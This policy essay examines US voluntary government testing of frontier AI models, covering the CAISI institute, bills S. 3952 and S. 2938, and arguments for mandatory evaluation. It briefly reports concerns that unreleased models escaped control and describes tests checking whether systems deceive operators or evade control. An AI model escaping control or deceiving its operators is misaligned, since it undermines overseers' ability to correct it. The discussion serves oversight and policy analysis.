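# Voluntary government testing of AI as a route to mandatory evaluation

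## What voluntary government testing is, and what a mandate would add

In voluntary government testing of AI, a company lets a public body examine its AI models, often before their release, and may refuse or withdraw without legal penalty. In the United States, a small office of the Commerce Department does this testing. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI ("the institute", for short). A mandate would require the same kind of testing by law and penalize companies that refuse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Congress had passed no law giving broad regulatory authority over AI by June 2025. The federal testing schemes of the following eighteen months are also voluntary. Some people who want a mandate see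 voluntary testing as the way to get one, while others see it as the most likely obstacle.

### What a test involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Evaluators call a capability dangerous when it would let a user, or the model acting by itself, cause serious harm.

To test a model's hacking ability, for example, a tester builds a small network of computers with no connection to the internet, plants a flaw in it and hides a file on the last machine. The tester gives the model ordinary hacking tools and tells it to fetch the file. After running the exercise perhaps twenty times and counting the successes, the tester repeats it on a network with better defenses. If last year's model never got past the first machine and this year's fetches the file in half the runs, the tester has measured a change in the risk.

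Even this simple test asks a good deal of a government. It needs engineers who can build the network and who know how to get the best out of a model. That second skill has a name, elicitation: the work of drawing out a model's full ability, so that a low score reflects inability and not poor effort by the tester. Safeguards get in the way here. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal reveals little about ability, since a determined user may find a way around it. Developers therefore frequently give the institute versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of May 2026. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency to which the institute belongs.)

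Some tests also require secret information. Judging whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work requires knowing what does work, and governments prefer to keep that knowledge secret. The institute's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. For expertise, the institute draws on the TRAINS Taskforce, which, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, brings together specialists from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health.

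Testing methods are still in development. NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Uplift matters most in biology, where testers can't safely let anyone finish the real task and have to compare people with and without the model on harmless substitutes.

To test AI models, a government needs staff, methods, secure computing, data and access to the models. It can buy most of these, but developers control access to the models that matter most. The institute needs no permission to test an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download. It has evaluated several Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that summer. The leading American companies keep their best models' parameters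 private, so nobody outside a company can test its model before release unless the company agrees. This is why the government sought agreements.

### The institute and its three names

The Biden administration set up the institute inside NIST after its 2023 executive order on AI, to develop tests and guidelines for advanced models. NIST works on measurement and helps industry write standards. It is not a regulator, and the institute had no power to demand models from companies, so it asked for them. On August 29, 2024, it announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the agreements as the first of their kind between the US government and industry.

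The Trump administration kept the office but changed its name and mission. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated June 3, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The new mission limited risk testing to "demonstrable" dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also added two tasks, studying foreign AI systems and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

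The testing of American models changed less than the rhetoric suggests. In his statement, Lutnick told the center to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead evaluations under them. By September, NIST (2025) had reported that the center had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in their systems, and that both companies had published accounts of specific improvements they made as a result. NIST is describing its own success, but the companies' posts support its account.

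On May 5, 2026, the institute announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's directives. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies those earlier agreements as the 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI.

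The institute got its third name in autumn 2026, when the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST had retitled its general web page on AI *Super intelligence* by September 30, and CAISI became CAISSI around the same time. Only the vocabulary seems to have changed. The tasks on the office's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". At the start of winter, the institute had about $10 million a year and no permanent director, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

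### What a developer agrees to, and what happens if it leaves

A developer that signs a voluntary testing agreement promises access to its models. Under the 2024 memoranda, the institute was to receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the company would also research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The 2026 agreements likewise cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and shared research, and NIST expects them to lead to "voluntary product improvements". Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes Microsoft's responsible-AI chief, Natasha Crampton, as saying that the company and the institute would test Microsoft's frontier models, assess safeguards and help reduce national security and large-scale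 public safety risks.

Neither NIST announcement mentioned a pass mark, a duty to delay a release after a bad result, or a penalty for leaving. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. A company that stopped sharing its models would only be going back on its word. The institute could still use the company's released products, with their safeguards, as any customer can, but it would lose early access and the versions without safeguards, which it cannot get elsewhere.

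Developers that refuse testing can face political pressure. In June 2026 the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for federal review, and *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) called the company the lone holdout among major US developers. Signing an agreement does not rule out government action either. Anthropic had been a partner of the institute for almost two years when the government banned its newest models over cybersecurity concerns, then lifted the ban some weeks later (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). The government can clearly put pressure on developers, but through means outside the testing agreements.

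A second voluntary scheme now runs alongside the institute's own, under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models cross its threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, get them. Developers are not required to take part or to provide a model. The White House finalized a framework for voluntary testing in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News'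 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what the companies were agreeing to.

### The steps from voluntary to compulsory

"Mandatory testing" can mean several things, and they differ a lot in what they demand of a company and of the government. From lightest to heaviest:

| Step | What the developer has to do | What the government has to have |
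|---|---|---|
| Publish its own tests | Evaluate its models and make the methods and results public | Somebody to read them and notice what is missing |
| Give access | Let government testers use the model, perhaps before release and with safeguards off | Secure computing and staff with the right clearances |
| Undergo testing | Cooperate with a full evaluation by the government | Its own tests, and enough people to run them on each new model |
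| Meet a standard | Keep the model within a stated limit, or fix it | A limit it can defend, and a test accurate enough to place a model on one side or the other |
| Obtain approval | Hold the model back until the government agrees to its release | All of the above, and quickly enough that review does not turn into an accidental ban |

How much a measure demands of a company and whether the company may decline it are separate questions. In the United States, the government already tests models from companies that have signed agreements, though no federal statute compels them to take part. A legislature could instead require companies only to publish information, with no government testing. The government may therefore learn less about a model under a mandate than under a voluntary agreement.

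What a mandate adds depends on the step. For publication, access and testing, it mostly makes participation broader and more lasting. Holdouts have to take part, as do newcomers with no relationship with Washington. A company cannot leave after an embarrassing result, and a new commerce secretary cannot simply renegotiate the terms. But a developer can still release a model that did badly, because compulsory testing has no consequences for poor results unless it is paired with a standard.

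Requiring approval goes further by making companies wait for permission before release. An American carmaker must meet federal safety standards but can sell a new car without prior approval, whereas a drug company can't sell a new medicine until the government approves it. For an AI company racing its competitors, a few weeks of waiting could cost more than the testing itself.

The right-hand column of the table matters as much as the middle one, because a government can require publication with almost no technical staff but needs more of them to run an approval system, unless it is willing to rely on outside testers or take the developers' word.

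### The stepping-stone argument

From that last point comes the main argument for starting with voluntary testing. It holds that testing capacity built without compulsion makes later mandatory evaluation more likely, sooner or better designed. Spelled out, it is a chain of four claims:

1. Capacity improves the tests. Evaluators who work on real models before release learn which methods hold up, in a way that they could not from published papers.
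2. Better tests win trust. Developers find that the government can handle their secrets, and legislators come to believe that the results mean something.
3. A political opening comes, through an accident, a scandal or a change of government, and lawmakers who had no time for the subject suddenly want a bill.
4. The law builds on what exists. Short of time, its drafters take over the tests and the institution they find, and make them compulsory.

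Each claim is plausible by itself, but the argument needs all four, which is some reason for caution. If each has a 70 percent chance of holding once the ones before it have held, the chance that all of them hold is about 24 percent. That figure is only an illustration, and a modest chance could still be worth taking, depending on how likely a mandate would have been without the voluntary stage.

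The phrase "more likely, sooner or better designed" also combines separate claims. Testing capacity might do nothing to bring about a law but could still make the law much better. Someone who doubts that voluntary testing changes the politics can accept this weaker claim, but it gives no reason to delay asking for a law while the capacity grows.

The claim about trust is the least clear of the four because it could mean trust in AI systems or trust in the tests. Crampton, in the same release, called ongoing and rigorous testing essential to building trust in advanced AI systems. The stepping-stone argument depends on lawmakers trusting the tests. Public trust in the systems can weaken support for a mandate, since people who feel safe because the government is already examining the models may see little need for a statute.

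People who find the chain convincing want the government to build its capacity first and compel developers afterwards. Many would start with codification, which means establishing in statute a body that so far exists only by executive decision. S. 3952, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would do this for the institute, and its first title opens with the word "Voluntary". A second group, also worried about the risks, wants binding requirements now because it expects a voluntary regime to become entrenched and take the place of law. A third group wants testing to stay voluntary permanently because it thinks cooperation gets the government what it needs without the cost and delay of regulation.

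Federal policy in late 2026 is closest to the last of these. After a meeting with President Trump in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that centers on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the commitment as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and as of early November his administration had not explained how it would check whether they were policing themselves.

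## The case for building testing capacity before compulsion

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law on frontier models, makes one of the fullest recent arguments for building capacity first. The company wants Congress to build up CAISI's expertise, operations and credibility, and to add new duties only along with the staff and money to carry them out. The law should require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation before public release "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". OpenAI has its own interests in the proposal, which would deny CAISI any power to block a release and would displace state laws on the same risks.

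The British government took a similar position earlier and had less to gain from it. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of the government's testing body, states that responsible action on advanced AI "requires governments to develop their own sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise". In February 2024 ministers said that every country would eventually need AI legislation, but that legislating would make sense only once understanding of the risks "has matured", according to Pinsent Masons' *AI laws inevitable but not right for today, says UK government*.

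### Writing a test into law

A legislature that makes a test compulsory has to specify the test or appoint someone who can. For several of the dangers that worry people most, nobody can yet specify one. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, reviewed OpenAI's proposal provision by provision and found that its main duties depend on measurements that don't exist. Evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. They have not settled on common methods even for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons. Definitions can also take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

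A government in a hurry might choose a bad test and then be stuck with it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that rules for new technologies often rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what lawmakers care about. If they draft carelessly, or the technology develops unexpectedly, the proxy stops tracking the rule's purpose and the rule becomes useless or harmful. Suppose a law counted a model as dangerous if it solved half of a named set of hacking exercises. Once ordinary models could do that, the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from the rest. If attackers found a method that the exercises left out, a dangerous model could go undetected.

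Voluntary guidance is easier to correct than binding rules. The institute can replace a poor test at any time, but an agency that changes a binding requirement has to give public notice, take comments and justify the change, as Khan points out. Privacy Laws & Business' *No AI law for now but recognition that it may be needed* reported that British ministers had the same worry about "quick-fix" rules that would soon be out of date.

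I would be wrong to stretch this argument to every kind of mandate.

The case for building capacity first is strong against a statute that names a particular test, but weaker against one that requires companies to hand over their models and lets the institute choose the tests. Khan considers public reporting requirements ready to enact, since state laws and the companies' own reports already supply templates. The case for waiting therefore applies mainly to standards and approval, the heaviest forms of compulsion.

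### Staff, data and working relations

Recruiting testers takes a long time. At a House hearing in July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the people the institute needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He hoped to attract them for "tours of duty". Much of the expertise exists only inside the leading companies, so the government has to hire from the firms it will examine and needs rules on conflicts of interest. If recruiting began only after Congress passed a mandate, the law could be in force for years before anyone could carry it out properly.

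The institute has had little money for recruiting. Its regular funding stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a federal technology loan, and says its British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

Working on real models also produces baseline data. Testers who have examined several generations of models know what an ordinary result looks like and how fast scores are rising. Without that knowledge, lawmakers would be guessing where to set a legal threshold. Voluntary agreements gave the institute its first chance to collect such data before models were released. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* lists the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic among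 the main achievements of the institute's first year.

Governments and companies also learn how to run tests together. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that companies had gone through federal cyber testing while the government was still designing the framework, and concluded that "a consistent and repeatable approach" was needed. That lesson is useful to anyone drafting a law, though it is also a complaint about improvised testing. It is weak evidence that testing wins developers' trust, because it comes from a company that chose to take part, and a mandate matters most for companies that would not volunteer.

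### A deadline and a small office

The most concrete argument for building capacity first is that a mandate may have little force without it. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to finish each evaluation within a period set by law. If it ran out of time because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concluded that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

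Suppose the deadline is 30 days and the institute has enough staff to finish two evaluations in that time. If five developers submit models in the same month, three models are released without a completed evaluation, even though all five developers have obeyed the law. A developer could avoid scrutiny by submitting in a busy month.

A testing mandate works badly without enough testers. Khan suggests matching the institute's funding to its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. A law could also keep a model off the market until its evaluation is complete, but the staff shortage would then delay three companies' products and give those companies good reason to lobby against the law.

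The House bill to codify the institute would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, told the July hearing that the institute needed closer to $100 million. Khan expects experts' pay and classified computing facilities to cause most of the strain, since running tests takes far less computing power than training a model.

She also warns that Congress could preempt state laws at once, while federal testing methods would take years to develop, leaving neither level of government with a working regime in the meantime. This is a reason to delay preemption until the institute is ready, but not to delay mandatory testing where the government can already enforce it.

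### What S. 3952 would set up

The Senate's main codification bill is S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Within 90 days of enactment, NIST's director would have to establish a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation, which was the institute's name when senators introduced the bill in February. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment of artificial intelligence systems".

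Some of the 17 functions listed in the bill would supply what a later mandate needs. The center would catalog the evaluation methods that industry and academia use, check whether they work, contribute to technical standards for testing, and support red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Other functions, such as drawing up a list of occupations for AI training, have little to do with safety testing. A consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups would advise the center at least once a quarter.

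NIST and the Energy Department would jointly run testbeds, using the national laboratories and, where necessary, classified facilities. They would have to prioritize security vulnerabilities, including autonomous hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and make tests automated and reproducible where practical. Developers could volunteer their models for a test program. The testbed and test programs would expire seven years after enactment, but the center would have no end date. Another section would expand the government's authority to hire technical experts.

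Companies would still control access to their models, because the center could assess systems only with public or volunteered information and the bill gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority. A company would decide which of its material was confidential, and only it and the center could see that material. The director could share aggregated, anonymized information with other agencies and the public. These terms should make companies more willing to cooperate, but they could also leave legislators with only aggregated information even when they most need details about one alarming result.

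Codifying the institute would make it harder to abolish, since a president could not close a statutory body by executive decision. Recent events show why its supporters want this protection. In April 2026 the White House removed the institute's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reported. S. 3952 would probably have prevented neither, because its section on the center sets no rule on who leads it and does not require it to publish evaluations. The bill would protect the office's survival more than its independence, but the stepping-stone argument requires the office to survive until lawmakers want a law.

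### Who asked for it, and why

S. 3952 has two Republican sponsors, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, and two Democratic ones, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. The lead sponsors' announcements praise voluntary standards without explaining why testing should be voluntary, so their reasons are partly a matter of inference. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) presents the bill as a match for President Trump's AI plans and the institute's "pro-innovation rebranding". Cantwell's version, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, still uses the name "AI Safety Institute" in one heading. A voluntary mandate let Republicans support an office that helps industry and promotes American standards, and let Democrats support a lasting body that examines dangerous systems. Neither had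 to vote for regulation. (Cantwell later went further, publishing a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported.)

Even a voluntary bill can fail. The 2024 version passed the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote, according to MeriTalk, but its supporters could not get it into that year's defense bill. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) attributes this to resistance from a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz, who now chairs the committee. The House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

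Companies and advocacy groups had campaigned together for codification in 2024, through two letters organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. More than 45 organizations signed the first, on July 29 (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, along with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign on AI's risks. Their reasons were largely commercial. In passages quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), the signatories argued that many businesses had held back from AI partly because they feared the risks of using it, and that voluntary standards would help with "de-risking adoption". They also argued that a statutory institute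 would give companies of all sizes a continuing voice in those standards.

The second letter, ITI and ARI (2024), went to the leaders of both chambers on October 21 with more than 60 signatories. Anthropic, Google, Intel, Lockheed Martin and others had joined by then. This time the signatories asked explicitly for an institute focused on research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation", with the resources to do it. They argued that other countries were founding their own institutes, and that the United States might otherwise let those countries "write the rules".

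The October letter contains neither "voluntary" nor "mandatory", so a company hoping for a helpful standards office and a safety group hoping for the beginnings of a regulator could both sign it. The letters are good evidence that a wide coalition wanted the institute to last, but they are little evidence of how many of the coalition's members would support compulsory testing.

### From a testing office to a testing law

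The arguments so far mostly support the claims that practice on real models improves the tests and that lawmakers can write a better law when they have an institution to build on. Supporters say much less about why they expect the law to pass. OpenAI's proposal has Congress imposing a mandate "once" the institute is ready, but it doesn't explain what would make Congress do so or who would decide that the institute was ready.

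Liu (2026) argues in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that voluntary schemes encourage cooperation, build regulators' technical skill and create openings for binding law, but concedes that the transition "doesn't happen naturally". Her example of success is NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework of 2014, which the White House made mandatory for federal agencies in 2017. Agencies that implemented it poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from 2012, never became law, although the administration openly intended it to. Industry and consumer advocates both attacked the 2015 draft bill, and no one in Congress sponsored it.

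The successful case is less encouraging than it looks, because the framework became compulsory only for bodies the president already controlled. It is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure. The government could use its purchasing power in a similar way with AI companies, as Liu recommends, but a developer that did not want federal contracts could ignore that pressure.

Other supporters expect a shock to create the political will. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that after a frightening incident "there might be a lot of interest in suddenly beefing up CAISI". That is plausible, and the history of car safety and other industries offers some evidence on it. But a larger institute could still need companies' permission to test their models.

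Of all the cases, Britain fits least well with the assumption that capacity leads to law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended that any narrow first bill on AI safety should aim to build regulatory capacity and scientific understanding. Britain had built a well-funded testing institute without such a bill, and in 2024 it elected a government that had promised to regulate the development of frontier AI. That government had still not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, appeared.

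## The case for binding requirements now

People who want immediate binding requirements agree that a government needs skilled testers, secure computers and data, but they think the law should come first. They argue that under a voluntary scheme officials see only what companies choose to show them, and that a law requiring companies to take part is also the fastest way to build testing capacity.

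### The letter to Senate leaders

In September 2026, while senators were negotiating a federal AI law, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter, which bears the date September 16. The signatories made three demands:

1. The government, and not the companies, should set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI.
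2. Independent evaluators should examine both the models and the way companies develop them, whether or not the companies agree.
3. Federal law should set a floor, leaving states free to pass stricter rules.

The demand about state law responded to the Senate's draft bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

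Some of the signatories, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, work mainly on AI's risks. Others, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, have much wider interests. Alex Bores, a New York State assemblyman, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, signed as individuals. Americans for Responsible Innovation had also co-organized the 2024 letters asking Congress to codify the institute. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed those letters, joining advocates in support of funding a testing office, but none of the four signed this one, which calls for binding requirements.

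The signatories called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward, but said they would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A company that volunteers a finished model for testing doesn't have to show anyone the model its engineers have been using for months, or explain what went wrong during training. The signatories complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control, and they wanted evaluators to examine models before internal use as well as before release. Their case is strong on this point, because evaluators can't ask to test a model they don't know exists.

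### The developer that declines

Voluntary testing also has a selection problem, because developers that have cut corners have good reason to decline, while careful developers risk little by taking part. If four of five developers take part and their models do well, the government can truthfully report that every model it tested was acceptable, even though the fifth developer's model may still endanger the public.

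In the United States this worry is less pressing than it sounds, at least for the moment. By mid-2026 Meta was the only major American holdout. The argument applies better to future entrants and to companies that sign up and then cooperate as little as they can. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, made a related point about private monitors after Anthropic compared its outside evaluator, the nonprofit METR, to a bank examiner. Bank examiners have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up, Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

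### Tests that are never ready

Advocates of immediate rules doubt the assumption behind building capacity first, that evaluators will eventually be ready, because the models keep changing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in June 2026 that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and were now writing most of the leading AI companies' software. Congress can take four years to pass one law. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that even the early policy responses of 2026 were at least a year behind the technology.

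Private auditors have the same difficulty. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If evaluators have to rebuild their tests for each generation of models, OpenAI's proposed mandate, which would start "once" the institute is competent, might never take effect.

Under a framework that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in August, developers would file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government on how far they had automated their own AI research, and would report any material change within four business days. The group proposed these reports because it considers automated AI research the capability most likely to let development outrun any fixed cycle for reviewing standards.

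Fast progress in AI is a reason to require companies to submit to whatever tests are current, but it is also a reason not to write today's tests into law.

### How a mandate could create capacity

The boldest argument for binding requirements now is that a mandate builds the capacity it seems to require. The argument has three parts, some more convincing than others.

Access to models is the easiest requirement to defend. Under the present agreements, the institute has to negotiate for a model with its safeguards removed, and each company can set limits on access. A law can list what developers must hand over.

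Mandatory testing would also improve the data. Testers would examine every frontier model in the same way, including those from developers that would have refused. A voluntary sample may leave out the worst models, so regulators who use it to set a legal threshold could conclude that models are safer than they are.

A mandate is much less certain to bring money. An agency with a legal duty to test every frontier model can support its budget request to Congress with a required workload, which an optional program lacks. A law could also charge developers for the testing, much as American drug companies pay fees toward the review of new medicines. But a mandate guarantees neither a larger budget nor fees. The leading bill for compulsory testing provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted when the bill appeared.

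Government testing is feasible because there are few frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five, few enough that the government might test their models itself faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could. Five companies can release many models in a year, but a government can begin testing with far fewer staff than a drug regulator has.

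### S. 2938: compel first, then decide what to regulate

The unfunded bill is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill would make testing mandatory straight away and use the results to work out the permanent rules, reversing the usual stepping-stone sequence, in which voluntary testing first produces the knowledge lawmakers need before they compel anyone. Its stated purpose is to give Congress the data and lessons it needs for federal oversight, so that lawmakers make regulatory decisions "on the basis of empirical testing".

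The bill would work in this order:

1. Any developer of a system whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations has to join a federal evaluation program and supply materials on request, including the model's code, training data and weights (its trained parameters). A developer that refuses may not release the system and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.
2. Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department sets up the program and begins testing, partly in classified settings. It looks for signs that a system might escape control, deceive its operators or help a foreign adversary build weapons.
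3. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary sends Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results. The plan has to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and say whether oversight needs a new agency or more money.
4. The secretary updates the plan every year. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperates fully can release a model that did badly in testing. Congress therefore doesn't have to know in advance which result is too dangerous. Hawley described the aim as oversight that would leave "Congress and the American people" better informed about the risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

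This is a clever answer to the problem of regulating in ignorance, but the schedule is tight. If the department takes its full 90 days to set up the program, it has 270 days to test models, analyze the results and write a plan for regulating the industry. The bill also fixes its threshold in the statute, and the secretary can change it only if Congress passes a joint resolution. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold while Congress was still debating a change. The bill also has no standing system for reporting harm that appears only after release. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, considers testing before release important but insufficient, and wants a system for reporting harmful events alongside it.

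Some observers doubt that the program would remain a fact-finding exercise. Chemical Facility Security News called the duty to supply information, backed by a fine, "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. Many supporters of binding rules would welcome that, but it gives companies worried about where testing leads a reason to fight the bill from the start. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

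### Why a developer would ask for compulsion

Amodei used to share some of the doubts about early legislation. *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so the company supported laws that required only disclosure, such as California's SB 53. By June 2026, Amodei had concluded that the risks had arrived, citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He called for mandatory testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. In effect, he thinks the capacity-first argument was right in 2023 and 2024 but no longer applies.

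Amodei went further on November 30, with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline of federal legislation based on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess each new frontier model whenever it began training the model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organizations that they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
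- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with "roughly employee-like access" would check whether a company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would hold back models that crossed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

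Parekh (2026) argues in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that the power to block training, combined with the pacing rule, comes close to a license to train. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He still opposes a general pause in AI development.

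The main reason for a developer to want binding requirements is competition. A company that delays a model for safety's sake loses customers and investors to its rivals. If the law makes everyone wait, each company loses less by being cautious. Amodei made a similar point about the risk to the public, saying that even if most companies behaved well, "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger people, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

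Anthropic announced that it would voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei recommends for the law. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's modeling to estimate that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both are median figures from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest how much a willing company will slow down when its competitors have no obligation to do the same.

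Anthropic could also benefit from rules that match what it already does, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused the company of regulatory capture, or using regulation to its own advantage. The crudest version of that charge is hard to sustain because the company's June proposal exempts most small rivals. According to Quartz (2026), it covers only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The argument about defection does not depend on Amodei's motives.

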